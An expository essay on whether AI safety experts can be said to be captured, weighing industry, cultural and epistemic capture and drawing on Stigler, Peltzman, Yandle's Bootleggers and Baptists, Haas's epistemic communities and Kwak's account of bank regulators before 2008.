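# Regulatory, cultural and epistemic capture as charges against expert communities

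## Experts, regulators and what a charge of capture says

Critics from quite different camps say that AI safety experts have been captured, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. AI safety experts are the researchers and policy specialists who work on severe risks from advanced AI, some of them inside the companies that build it and some outside. The term "capture" comes from the study of regulation, where it means that an agency with a duty to the public has come to serve somebody else, usually the industry it oversees.

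Some people who allege capture mean that the experts serve the AI companies. They claim that cautious-sounding advice ends up making money for the firms, either because strict rules keep competitors out or because weak rules let the firms do as they like. This charge, industry capture, follows the tradition of the economist George Stigler, and the evidence for it would be payments, jobs and rules that favour the firms.

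Others who allege capture mean that experts and company staff move in the same circles, admire the same people and have come to see the world the same way. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. It can happen without any payment, so clean accounts don't refute the charge. Those making it need to show that the shared circles changed what the experts think.

Some critics argue that donors and a movement with a fixed belief about AI, rather than AI companies, chose the experts, paid them and kept the field going. This is a charge of epistemic capture, and testing it would require evidence about who got grants and posts, and what happened to people who disagreed. A researcher who has never taken money from an AI company has a good answer to the charge of industry capture, but would need other evidence to answer this one.

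In practice the accusations overlap. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, casts AI safety advocates as the "Baptists" in the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulatory capture. The theory is named after the supporters of bans on Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists backed on moral grounds and bootleggers backed because the bans were good for business. The Baptists can be sincere, and can hold their belief for any reason, while someone else profits.

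### Influence without authority

A regulator can fine a company or refuse it a licence, but most experts can do neither, so an expert community has to exert influence in other ways. An expert community consists of the people whose specialised knowledge governments rely on in one policy field. Christensen, Holst and Molander (2022), in *Expertise, policy-making and democracy*, find them in ministries, interest groups, think tanks and consultancies as well as universities.

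The most obvious way for experts to influence policy is to give advice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out where AI researchers from around the world agree about which safety research should come first. It also goes somewhat beyond research, warning against treating progress in AI as an adversarial race between global powers. Politicians are free to ignore such advice. Christensen and colleagues recall that during the coronavirus pandemic the Belgian and Dutch governments at times resisted expert calls for radical measures, while Norway and Denmark imposed stricter lockdowns than their epidemiologists recommended.

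Testing gives experts more influence, because those who design the tests have a large say in what counts as dangerous, even if they have no power to ban anything. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to evaluate advanced models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) suggests that their place inside government helped them negotiate access to leading models, since a company that refuses voluntary testing may face stronger measures. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) counts the spread of these institutes among the AI safety community's successes, and attributes that success partly to evaluations that produce numbers and to steps that policymakers can carry out.

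Experts also take jobs in government. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, which opened a special issue of *International Organization*, argued that a group of experts makes its influence last by gaining bureaucratic power inside national administrations and international secretariats. The distinction between expert and regulator then becomes less clear. Governments sometimes remove it deliberately, as when they let an independent central bank set interest rates.

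Experts' influence is hardest to see from outside when they set the terms of debate. By explaining which options cannot work, they shorten the list before any politician chooses from it. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote that the definition of the alternatives "is the supreme instrument of power." Expert networks also have more influence when they arrive early, or in a technocratic phase of the policy process, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), which draws on earlier work. The other conditions it lists are an uncertain and salient issue, access to decision makers, a coherent policy field, and a coalition more credible and cohesive than its rivals.

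Influence can also run the other way. Haas points out that leaders sometimes call in experts to justify what they already want to do, and to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. So a close match between expert advice and government policy is not enough to show who persuaded whom.

### Haas's epistemic communities

Haas gave the standard name to expert groups that influence policy in these ways. An epistemic community is a network of professionals whose competence in some domain is widely recognised and who can claim authority over the knowledge that policy in that domain needs. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

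1. Values, which give them a reason to act together.
2. Causal beliefs about what produces the central problems in their field, and so about which policies would lead to which outcomes.
3. Tests of validity, meaning criteria that the members themselves have settled on for weighing and accepting knowledge.
4. A policy enterprise: a common set of practices aimed at a set of problems, presumably from a conviction that human welfare will gain.

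Scholars have often applied the definition of an epistemic community as if it required members to be natural scientists, though it does not. Cross (2013) complains in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on the subject has been limited to groups of scientists.

The definition separates epistemic communities from similar groups. Economists as a whole are a profession, in Haas's terms, because they share methods but no common set of values. Keynesian economists, who do share values and push a particular set of policies, might be an epistemic community. A government department differs because it works largely to protect its mission and budget. Haas says that if anomalies undermined the causal beliefs of an epistemic community, its members would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. A case study of whaling in the special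 issue distinguishes an epistemic community of whale scientists from the managers of the whaling industry, who form an economic interest group, and from a lobbying coalition of environmentalists.

Showing that a group of experts is tight-knit, shares a moral outlook, judges its own work by its own standards and wants something from government is not enough to establish capture. Critics often point to these traits, but they are all part of the definition and are normal in an influential expert community.

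Fitting the definition does not clear a community of the charge of capture either. Haas says explicitly that epistemic communities supply consensus, not necessarily truth. A critic could also fairly point to a tension in the essay. Members are supposed to withdraw when the evidence turns against them, yet Haas also says that their networks give moral support to people with marginal beliefs and inhibit them from recanting later. If the networks' influence is strong enough, members may never withdraw.

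### From regulators to experts

Scholars developed capture theory to explain how regulators behave. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define regulatory capture as the consistent or repeated shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the intent and action of the industry itself. University researchers and think-tank analysts don't regulate anything, so nearly every term in that definition needs some adapting before it applies to them.

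Economists use ordinary incentives to explain how regulators are captured, without supposing that anyone is corrupt. Regulators may want jobs in the industry later, they need information that the industry holds, and they spend their days among people who think the industry's work is important. In *Preventing Economists' Capture*, Zingales (2014), a finance professor, asked why the same pressures would not affect economists.

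The pressures behind regulatory capture have close counterparts in academic life. Economists whose views suit business get board seats and consulting work more easily. Companies own data that can make a researcher's career, and they choose whom to share it with. Zingales describes a younger colleague who wrote favourably about payday loans and was then offered a field study by a payday lender. The lender had no say over her conclusions, but a result that embarrassed it would have put later collaboration in doubt. The studies that get done will therefore tend to make lenders look good, even if nobody does anything improper. Many business professors also admire successful executives and want their respect.

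Zingales also looked for signs of this in the debate on executive pay. Among the 150 papers on the subject downloaded most from a large online archive before 2008, those in leading economics journals were significantly more likely than the rest to find pay levels justified. In a survey of senior economists, those who had served on a corporate board were four times as likely as the others to disagree that the typical chief executive earns more than he or she contributes. This evidence is only suggestive, because Zingales personally sorted the papers from their abstracts, and the survey cannot show whether serving on a board changes economists' minds or boards choose economists who already agree. Zingales replies that industry gets a sympathetic faculty either way. That seems right for industry, but the distinction matters a great deal to a critic who wants to say that a particular expert's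 opinion changed under pressure.

The pressures also vary. Zingales writes that "a generic captor does not exist", because different fields depend on different outsiders. Tenure weakens the career pressure, and public data makes researchers less dependent on companies. Economists who write for a general audience may instead be tempted to attack business, since there is plenty of demand for such attacks.

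Two difficulties remain that do not arise with regulators. The first is that experts are a step removed from the harm. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, treat academics and think tanks as intermediaries through which industry influences policymakers. The paper counts this as capture only if it results in a policy against the public interest. Its authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024. Academic capture came up in ten interviews as a channel of industry influence, but most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at that point. Doole, Stephens and Bertram, who write about environmental regulation, take a broader view and treat capture as a risk throughout a regulatory system. On that view, biased advice is a problem even before anyone acts on it.

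The other difficulty is the baseline. A critic who says that a regulator has strayed needs some account of the public interest, and one who says that experts have strayed needs an account of what they would otherwise have studied and believed. *Beyond regulatory capture*, a study of standards that protect the US power grid from cyberattack, objects that most work on capture assumes that expertise forms outside politics and could therefore be neutral. It argues that expert knowledge carries values and forms within politics from the start. If so, there is no version of AI safety or epidemiology free of values and politics to use as a baseline. A critic can still compare experts who face a pressure with experts who do not, but has to specify the comparison.

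### Captor, captive, channel, deviation

Anyone who accuses experts of capture has to identify a captor, a captive whose judgement or work changes, a channel through which the captor reaches the captive, and a deviation, meaning how the result differs from what it should have been. These four parts differ between charges of regulatory, cultural and epistemic capture.

| | Industry capture | Cultural capture | Epistemic capture |
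|---|---|---|---|
| **Captor** | The regulated firms | The industry's social and professional world | Funders or a movement committed to a conclusion |
| **Captive** | Regulators, or the experts who advise them | Regulators or experts who share that world | A research field and the people who enter it |
| **Channel** | Money, jobs, data, access | Group identity, status, personal relationships | Grants, training, hiring, choice of research topics |
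| **Deviation** | Rules or advice serve the firms' material interest | Experts adopt the industry's outlook without payment or conscious favour | The field neglects some questions and holds its conclusion more firmly than the evidence warrants |

Epistemic capture has the most unusual captor. Carpenter and Moss still allow for such a captor, because they accept that labour unions or activists could also capture a regulation, for instance activists who value safety more than the general public does.

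"Epistemic capture" has no settled definition. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, use it for the industry's influence over academic research and the media, and distinguish it from regulatory capture. Saltelli, Dankel and colleagues (2021), in *Science, the endless frontier of regulatory capture*, treat "cultural capture" and "cognitive capture" as the same thing, and describe corporate lobbyists climbing an "epistemic ladder" from disputes over evidence to the public's whole view of science and regulation. Writers can therefore use the same terms to accuse either AI companies or the people who warn about AI. From here on, epistemic capture means that funders or a movement committed to a conclusion control what a field studies and believes. Company funding that biases academic research, which Birhane and colleagues would call epistemic capture, is classed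 as industry capture.

### Three expert communities

AI safety is the youngest of the three communities. Much of it grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and that supplies much of the field's money and staff. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close networks, a shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, a large influence on policy for a fairly small group, and a risk of intellectual monoculture. It is less clear whether the community has a single policy enterprise in Haas's sense, because some members build the most advanced models while others want that work to stop.

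Nuclear arms control experts are the physicists, strategists and other specialists who study how to limit nuclear weapons and prevent their use. They are a standard example of an expert community. The 1992 special issue includes Emanuel Adler's study of the American community and its Soviet counterpart, and *Activism by the AI Community* cites the role of nuclear scientists and strategists in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against each other's missiles. An important difference from the AI experts is that the regulated industry is harder to identify, because arms control treaties bind governments, and the firms that make the weapons sell to those same governments.

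Public health experts include epidemiologists, virologists and physicians, many of them in government agencies. The COVID pandemic gave them what Christensen and colleagues call immense agenda-setting power, and showed how much they could disagree. Swedish authorities recommended much softer measures than their Nordic neighbours, and the Dutch public health agency long doubted the value of face masks. Experts advised the British government to delay its first lockdown, and critics accused them of paying too much attention to what politicians wanted. The captor in that complaint is the government of the day, which is not the captor in any of the three charges. Wagner's *How Not to Design Expert Bureaucracy* (2026) connects the worry about whether US agency scientists can be trusted after COVID to the design of administrative law and the place it gives political officials in the agencies and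 the White House.

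## Capture by the regulated industry

In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney, who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, which had created a commission to regulate the railroads. Olney argued that the commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision without supervising very much, and he expected it to lean further towards "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older. The wise course, he wrote, was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it." The political scientists Samuel Huntington (1952) and Marver Bernstein (1955) relied on the letter in their early work on captured agencies. But Carpenter and Moss point out that people have read too much into it. Olney was making a prediction, and other evidence is needed to show that the commission did what he hoped.

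Huntington and Bernstein described agencies that industries used for their own ends, but they had little theory of why this happened. Carrigan and Coglianese, in their chapter *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, credit the Chicago economist George Stigler with adding one. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. The state can force people to pay and to obey, which no company can do, however rich. Stigler thought that industries try to get this power used on their behalf and usually succeed, so that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mostly works to its advantage. He accepted that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, hurt an industry, but regarded them as exceptions that the same theory could explain.

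### What industries want from the state

Stigler listed four things that an industry might ask for:

1. Money. By 1968 US airlines had received $1.5 billion in air-mail subsidies, whether or not they carried mail.
2. Control over the entry of new rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.
3. Power over substitutes and complements. Butter producers would like the state to hold back margarine and encourage bread.
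4. Price-fixing. In an industry with many firms somebody will always be tempted to undercut the rest, so a regulator with the legal power to set prices is useful even to an industry that already controls entry.

Stigler argued that industries usually prefer other kinds of help to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it. His example was the quota on imported oil, which cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that they would have had to share it with every new refinery. Defenders of the quota said that it protected the country's oil supply in case of war, but a tariff would have done that too, and the Treasury would have kept the proceeds.

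Trucking shows how well entry control can keep new firms out. The number of licensed interstate carriers in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, even though they carried far more freight and thousands of firms applied for new certificates.

Stigler saw three limits on what an industry can get from regulation. Small firms have more weight in politics than in the market, so they take a bigger share of the benefits. The smallest refineries, for example, got import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used, while the largest got 3.8 percent. Official procedures are also slow and cost money. Finally, outsiders get a say, which is why railroads found it hard to close lines that lost money.

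### How ten firms can beat 100 million consumers

It isn't obvious why a democracy would put up with this, since consumers have far more votes than producers. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers $3 each and gives ten firms $20 million each. Consumers lose $300 million and the firms gain $200 million, so society is $100 million worse off. If everyone understood the rule and voted on it, a large majority would reject it.

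Now suppose that fighting the rule costs a consumer $30, including the time spent learning about it and complaining to a politician, and that lobbying for it costs each firm $1 million. No sensible consumer would spend $30 to save $3, but each firm will spend $1 million to gain $20 million. Politicians therefore hear only from the ten firms, and the rule passes.

Cheaper campaigning wouldn't necessarily help consumers defeat the rule. Even if it cost them $1 each, every consumer would do better to let the others pay, since those who didn't pay would benefit equally from the rule's defeat. The firms are also tempted to free-ride, but with only ten of them it hardly matters, because a single firm could pay the entire $10 million lobbying bill and still come out $10 million ahead.

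The economist Mancur Olson set out the general problem of collective action six years before Stigler's article. Stigler added some features of voting that make it worse. People vote rarely, and on all issues at once, so someone who objects to the oil quota can't vote against it alone. A politician who turns down ten large industries can expect all ten to back a rival, and can't win office on the votes of people who mildly oppose oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards.

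Parties need resources as well as votes, and an industry can supply both. Stigler's examples of resources include campaign contributions, jobs for party workers and business for politicians' firms. He conjectured that many politicians are lawyers because everyone employs lawyers, so an industry can reward a congressman by hiring his law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a physician.

The result depends on who bears the cost. If the same $300 million fell on 100 corporate customers, at $3 million each, and they too could organise for $1 million apiece, each would have good reason to fight. Stigler's theory therefore implies that industry wins most easily when the losers are numerous and scattered and each loses only a little, not that it always wins.

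### Trucks, barbers and veterinarians

Stigler tested his theory on two kinds of state regulation. In the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks, which had begun to take business from the railroads. Trucks threatened the railroads most on short routes. If the railroads had influenced the limits, states where freight travelled only short distances by rail should have set lower ones. Stigler also expected higher limits in states with many farm trucks, because farmers had political power, and in states with better roads.

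The data broadly fit the prediction. With the other two factors held constant, an extra 100 miles in the average rail haul was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks and 7,900 pounds higher for six-wheel trucks. Together, the three factors accounted for half of the variation between states in the four-wheel limits but only a quarter in the six-wheel limits. Road quality had no statistically clear effect on the six-wheel limits.

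Carrigan and Coglianese, drawing on work by Carpenter, suggest that a concern for safety alone could also have produced this pattern. Sparsely populated states have long rail hauls because goods have further to go, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. It is harder to explain on safety grounds why Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station but just 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. That rule is probably better evidence of the railroads' influence than the regression is.

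The other test concerned occupational licences, which keep out competitors because practising without one is a crime. Stigler looked at when each state first required a licence for eleven occupations, from barbers to embalmers. He expected licensing to come earlier where the occupation was large, since it would have more votes, and where its members lived in big cities, since they could organise more easily. The results were weaker than in the first test. Nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected, and he admitted that the results were "not robust". When he pooled the occupations, living in cities had a clear effect but size did not. That at least fits the argument about organising costs, the more distinctive part of the theory.

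Veterinarians were the only occupation in the sample whose customers, the livestock farmers, were a well-defined group that could organise against them. States with a lot of livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later, as the theory implies.

Stigler also compared professions in 1960 and found that the licensed ones earned an average of $8,741 a year, against $5,768 for the unlicensed. He assumed that the licensed professions had also earned more before licensing, but licences could have raised their incomes by keeping out competitors. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that the licensing dates could also fit a state acting in the public interest. If licences protect customers from bad practitioners, such a state would introduce them first where many people used the service, which is also where the occupation would be large and urban.

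The evidence in Stigler's article, the most famous on capture, is quite thin, and Stigler himself claimed only "a modicum" of support from the comparison of professions. He was much more confident about the remedy. He thought economists who scolded the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railroads were doing something as pointless as scolding a grocery chain for selling groceries. In his view, reformers who wanted a different commission would have to change who supported it politically and what its members were rewarded for.

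### Peltzman's regulator, who wants everyone's support

Sam Peltzman, who did more than anyone to develop the theory, had been Stigler's doctoral student. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, quotes his story of finding that federal deposit insurance had sharply reduced the number of new banks. Stigler, who then still thought that regulation mostly had no effect, told him to come back in six months with "the right answer". Peltzman never found the result Stigler expected, and Stigler eventually conceded. By 1971 Stigler was citing a 60 percent fall in entry into banking as evidence for his own theory.

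In 1976 Peltzman corrected something else. In the example of the ten firms the industry takes everything, but a politician who wants to stay in office has reason to keep consumers at least a little happy. Peltzman turned this into a maximisation problem. Let p be the price that the regulator sets and π(p) the industry's profit at that price. The regulator's political support is

M(p, π(p)).

Support falls when the price rises, because consumers dislike it, and increases with profit, because firms reward whoever provides it. The regulator chooses the price that makes M as large as possible. At that price a small further increase gains exactly as much support from the industry as it loses among consumers:

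M<sub>π</sub> · π′(p) = −M<sub>p</sub>

Here M<sub>π</sub> is the support gained from an extra dollar of profit, π′(p) is the profit gained from a slightly higher price, and M<sub>p</sub>, which is negative, is the direct effect of the price on support. The right-hand side is positive, so π′(p) must be positive too, which means profit is still rising with price at the price the regulator chooses. A monopolist would raise the price until profit stopped rising, so the regulated price is below the monopoly price. It is above the competitive price as long as a small increase from the competitive price gains more support through profit than it loses directly.

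Suppose firms can make a product for $20 and sell 100 − p units at price p. Competition would drive the price down to $20, while a monopolist would charge $60 and make $1,600. If each dollar of profit brings the regulator one unit of support, and each dollar added to the price loses 40 units, the regulator gets the most support by setting the price at $40, and the industry makes $1,200. If consumers ignore prices, the regulator sets the monopoly price of $60, which is the purest form of Stigler's result. If each dollar added to the price loses 80 units instead, the price falls to $20.

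Cutting the price from $60 to $59 would reduce the industry's profit only from $1,600 to $1,599. Even a regulator who cares a great deal about the industry will give consumers that cut, since the firms lose almost nothing. A rule can therefore benefit the public somewhat even when the industry has a lot of influence over the regulator. A rule that leaves the firms with some profit also doesn't show that they control the regulator.

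### Rules that are too strict and rules that are too weak

The industries in Stigler's article mostly wanted more regulation, but many companies want less. In an essay in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2021), a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, Carpenter distinguishes Stigler's entry-barrier capture, which produces strict rules that keep competitors out, from what he calls corrosive capture, which produces weak rules or weak enforcement. For example, a legislature or agency may intend a rule to protect the public, but a captured agency then waters it down when interpreting or applying it. Either kind of capture can be strong, meaning the public would be better off with no regulation, or weak, meaning the regulation does less good than it could but is still worth having.

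Karthik Ramanna, another contributor, suggests that the form of capture depends on whether large firms have a natural cost advantage. If they do, they have little to fear from newcomers and do best when the state leaves them alone. If small firms can produce just as cheaply, established firms need the state to keep small competitors out. This is a sensible guess about motives, but a firm's size alone doesn't show what it lobbied for.

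The two kinds of capture imply opposite policies, so a critic has to say which one they are alleging. Otherwise they can treat a strict rule as proof that big firms are shutting out competitors and a lax rule as proof that those firms have got their way, and no rule could count against the charge. Critics of AI companies' lobbying make both accusations. The remedies also differ. Ramanna observes that followers of Stigler want to deregulate, while people worried about corrosive capture want new institutions to oversee the existing ones.

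The same reforms can attract both complaints. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act to make banks safer. Peltzman, in the article that Conversable Economist discusses, says the cost of complying with it drove many smaller banks out of business. In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, the finance professor Anat Admati complains that the post-crisis reforms were far too complicated and still inadequate, and she blames political pressure from the banks. Both could be right, because rules can require a lot of paperwork, which large banks handle more easily, without making the large banks much safer.

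### Bootleggers and Baptists

In Stigler's account, politicians trade favours with industries and what anyone says in public hardly matters, but Bruce Yandle thought that it did. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, hoping to teach regulators some economics so that they would stop writing such expensive rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalls finding that many of them already knew quite a lot of economics. He was even more surprised that people from the regulated industries were sometimes afraid he would succeed in getting rid of the rules.

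Yandle explained this with the alliance of Baptists and bootleggers behind the Sunday liquor laws, which let bootleggers sell illegal liquor without competition. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) states the general theory that social regulation lasts when both kinds of supporter want it. The Baptists supply a public reason for the rule, which politicians can repeat to voters, and the bootleggers help pay the political costs from their expected profits. The Baptists also help ensure that the authorities enforce the law, so the bootleggers don't have to.

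Baptists and bootleggers don't want exactly the same thing, however. A Baptist might happily ban Sunday drinking altogether, while a bootlegger wants to ban only the legal sale of alcohol. Yandle therefore advises looking at how a rule is meant to achieve its purpose, especially whether it prescribes a particular technology or treats new plants more harshly than old ones.

His favourite example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive equipment for cleaning the smoke, even if the plant burned clean coal. The rule pleased most environmental groups. It also pleased producers of dirty, high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because power companies now had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the west. A limit on emissions would have let each plant choose the cheapest way to meet it, without favouring eastern coal.

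Yandle also gives the example of the northern spotted owl. In the early 1990s the government restricted logging on more than five million acres of federal forest to protect the bird, and the price of timber rose sharply. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had employed biologists to look for owl habitat on land it didn't own. It also had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres, but it made $86.6 million in one quarter, 81 percent more than a year earlier.

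The R Street Institute's argument about AI safety advocates applies this theory. As an accusation against the advocates, it is weaker than it may sound, because the theory doesn't require the Baptists to have been captured. They would have wanted the law anyway, and they may be right about alcohol. If anyone was captured, it was the legislature. To show that the Baptists themselves were captured, a critic would need evidence that the bootleggers had changed the Baptists' beliefs or demands.

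The presence of bootleggers also doesn't show that a law is bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, agrees that companies often support a rule to stop rivals from undercutting them, but says that such a rule may still do more good than harm, and that the only way to tell is to weigh its costs and benefits. Yandle remarks, as a compliment to the theory, that once people know it they find bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. This is also a reason for caution. Almost any law makes money for somebody, so finding a company that profits is much easier than showing that it influenced the law.

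### What happened after 1971

Events soon challenged the theory, partly in the industries that Stigler had used to illustrate it. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the US government deregulated airlines, trucking, natural gas and telecommunications. Deregulation gives some support to his view that the old rules had served producers, but it is hard to reconcile with his account of why such rules exist, because the producers were still organised and in several cases fought to keep the rules.

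Peltzman describes seeing some of this himself in his essay for Lancieri and colleagues. In 1970–71 he worked for President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers and sat on a committee that was considering more competition in trucking and rail freight. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against it. The railroads and the companies that shipped goods stood to gain, but did little. The plan ended when the Republican leader in the House of Representatives called a meeting and explained that most members of Congress had truckers and a branch of the union in their districts. Up to this point, the episode fits Stigler's theory well.

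The Republican leader, Gerald Ford, became president a few years later and told his advisers to make transport deregulation their highest priority. Within five years the government had adopted everything on the committee's old list. Peltzman's explanation is that inflation had made falling prices politically attractive and Congress was tired of paying for the losses of a bankrupt railroad. Yandle gave a more general explanation in 1983, arguing that changes in technology, energy prices and where people live can make a regulation less valuable even to the firms it protects. This fits AT&T, the telephone monopoly, which found that the rules protecting it also kept it out of promising new markets, but it fits the truckers less well, since they resisted deregulation so hard.

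Environmental and safety regulation, which expanded rapidly in the 1970s, was a bigger problem for the theory because industry opposed it almost everywhere. Carpenter points out that the established drug companies fought the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 "tooth and nail", although they stood to gain most from keeping newcomers out. He also objects that Stigler inferred the purpose of a rule from its effects.

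Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation at the White House from 2009 to 2012, is harsher and calls Stigler's claim "false, even a kind of fairy tale". One of his examples is a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars, which manufacturers strenuously opposed and the government expected to cost more than $600 million a year. Sunstein is a former regulator defending regulators, and he picked the examples. Carpenter, who agrees with him that Stigler was wrong, thinks Stigler had a different kind of regulation in mind, such as the whole system of restrictions on trucking. Even so, anyone defending a claim about what happens "as a rule" has to explain thousands of rules like the one on cameras.

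Fifty years later, Peltzman judged the 1971 account of the captured regulator "overstated but highly provocative". He now distinguishes the creation of regulation from its operation. Industries often, perhaps usually, resist a new regulation. Once it exists, though, they have every reason to deal with the regulator year after year, and they usually end up with a large say in how it works. Firms that fought a law can therefore still capture the agency that carries it out. This distinction helps in assessing charges against experts, because much of their work comes at the later stage, when somebody has to decide what to test and how much risk is acceptable, and most voters have stopped paying attention.

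In the same collection, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese criticizes Stigler for exaggerating, treating "the industry" as if all its firms wanted the same thing, relying on crude statistics and repeating much that political scientists had already said. He still thinks that "we are all Stiglerians now", since hardly anyone studies regulation today without asking what business gets out of it. He thinks the article succeeded partly because it was largely right about the influence of business, and partly because of its drama and good timing. Stigler presented the regulator, the apparent hero, as the villain, just as Americans were losing faith in government. The share who said they could usually trust the federal government to do what is right fell from 77 percent in 1964 to 36 percent in 1974.

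Bad policy can have causes other than capture. The economist Andrei Shleifer, another contributor, gives the example of American firefighters. Between 1987 and 2017 the number of fires in the United States fell by 43 percent while the number of firefighters rose by 54 percent. Many of them now race ambulances to medical emergencies, which Shleifer says saves few lives, if any. In his view officials adopted the policy because they didn't understand the evidence, and the firefighters' unions then made it impossible to drop. Someone who looked only at the unions' influence today would wrongly conclude that it produced the policy.

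Sunstein thinks that regulators usually issue a rule because they believe it will do good, and that scholars should ask where those beliefs come from. Regulators hear from companies, but also from journalists, academics and campaigners, and they find some of these people more credible than others. Stigler's theory explains what an industry can give a politician in return for a favour, but not why an official who wants nothing from the industry might come to agree with it.

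## Cultural capture through shared identity, status and networks

American bank regulators before the financial crisis of 2007–09 are the main example of officials who seem to have sided with an industry without taking anything in return. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) begins with a lawsuit that Barbara Smiley, a Californian, brought against Citibank in 1992, arguing that its credit card late fees broke California law. While the case was in the courts, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed a regulation that classed late fees as "interest". Under federal law, this meant that Citibank only had to obey the law of South Dakota, where it had located its credit card business. Twenty-five states supported Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and the bank won.

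Other agencies were just as helpful to the banks. The Federal Reserve let banks expand into the securities business. All four main banking agencies relaxed the rules on how much capital banks had to hold against complex financial products. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the big investment banks use their own models to calculate their capital, and barely used the oversight powers it got in return. Many people objected at the time. When the Comptroller's office proposed in 2003 to override more state laws, it received over 2,700 comment letters. Excluding form letters, the vast majority opposed the plan, but the office kept the core of it.

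Many of these policies contributed to the crisis, so this looks like industry capture, but Kwak thinks it would be hard to prove. Carpenter and Moss's definition requires regulation to move away from the public interest, and a terrible outcome doesn't show that a decision was bad when officials made it. There were also respectable arguments for deregulation, such as that credit might get cheaper if banks didn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules on fees. Some decisions are harder to defend. The Office of Thrift Supervision let IndyMac, a failing lender, backdate a capital injection to look sounder. But Kwak doesn't think such cases justify a verdict on deregulation as a whole.

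Staff moved back and forth between the regulatory agencies and the banks, but according to ProMarket, an online publication about competition and regulation, there was no evidence that regulators knowingly acted against the public or that the industry paid them to. Most seem to have believed in what they were doing, which leaves the question of why so many of them made mistakes that favoured the banks.

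In Kwak's account of cultural capture, officials fall back on cues about whom to trust when an issue is technical and the arguments on each side are hard to compare. He describes three such cues. Suppose a regulator meets a lawyer for a Wall Street bank. They went to the same law school, so she seems like one of his own group (identity). She earns several times what he does (status). Their children go to the same school, so he will keep running into her (relationships). Any of these could make him more willing to accept her argument, regardless of its merits.

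### Identity

Psychologists have known for decades that people favour their own group even when it is based on something trivial. In one of the experiments that Kwak cites, Chen and Li (2008), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, grouped participants, mostly University of Michigan students, by whether they preferred paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky. Members of each group then had ten minutes to help one another identify the painters of two more pictures by online chat. When participants later divided tokens worth real money between a member of their own group and a member of the other, they favoured their own by a margin of 32 to 38 percent of the total.

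The participants also played games in pairs. They were 19 percent more likely to reward a partner from their own group for good behaviour, and 13 percent less likely to punish one for bad behaviour. To measure the favouritism, Chen and Li assumed that each player cares about a weighted average of the two payoffs:

u = w · (partner's payoff) + (1 − w) · (own payoff)

For players who were ahead of their partner, the estimate of w, the weight they put on the partner's payoff, was 0.47 if the partner came from the same group and 0.32 if not. A Klee admirer who was ahead therefore valued a dollar for another Klee admirer at about 90 cents of their own money (0.474/0.526), and a dollar for a Kandinsky admirer at about 48 cents. In sessions without groups, the figure was about 75 cents.

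That is a large effect for a taste in paintings, but it isn't universal. Chen and Li mention a study in which bare group labels made no difference to cooperation. *Groupy vs. NonGroupy Social Preferences* (2016) points out that most of these experiments estimate average behaviour, so they don't show how many people are biased and how many don't care about groups at all. Goette, Huffman and Meier (2012), in *The Impact of Social Ties on Group Interactions*, add that economists have almost always studied labels, such as "blue" and "red" groups, with no social ties behind them. Regulators and bankers do have such ties, and the effect on them might well be stronger. The bigger problem is that these participants were giving away money, while Kwak's claim is about what regulators believe.

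Kwak thinks identity could affect regulators in two ways. They might feel closer to bankers or their lobbyists than to consumers and their advocates, and so trust them more. They might also be influenced by how they see their own job. A regulator who sees himself as the steward of an efficient financial system will be more open to the idea that late fees make credit cheaper than one who sees himself as a defender of ordinary people against big companies, even if both want ordinary people to be better off.

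Both effects probably favoured the banks. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so officials were often dealing with people much like themselves, but later in their careers. Until Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, no federal agency's main task was to protect consumers of financial products, so few people became bank regulators to protect consumers.

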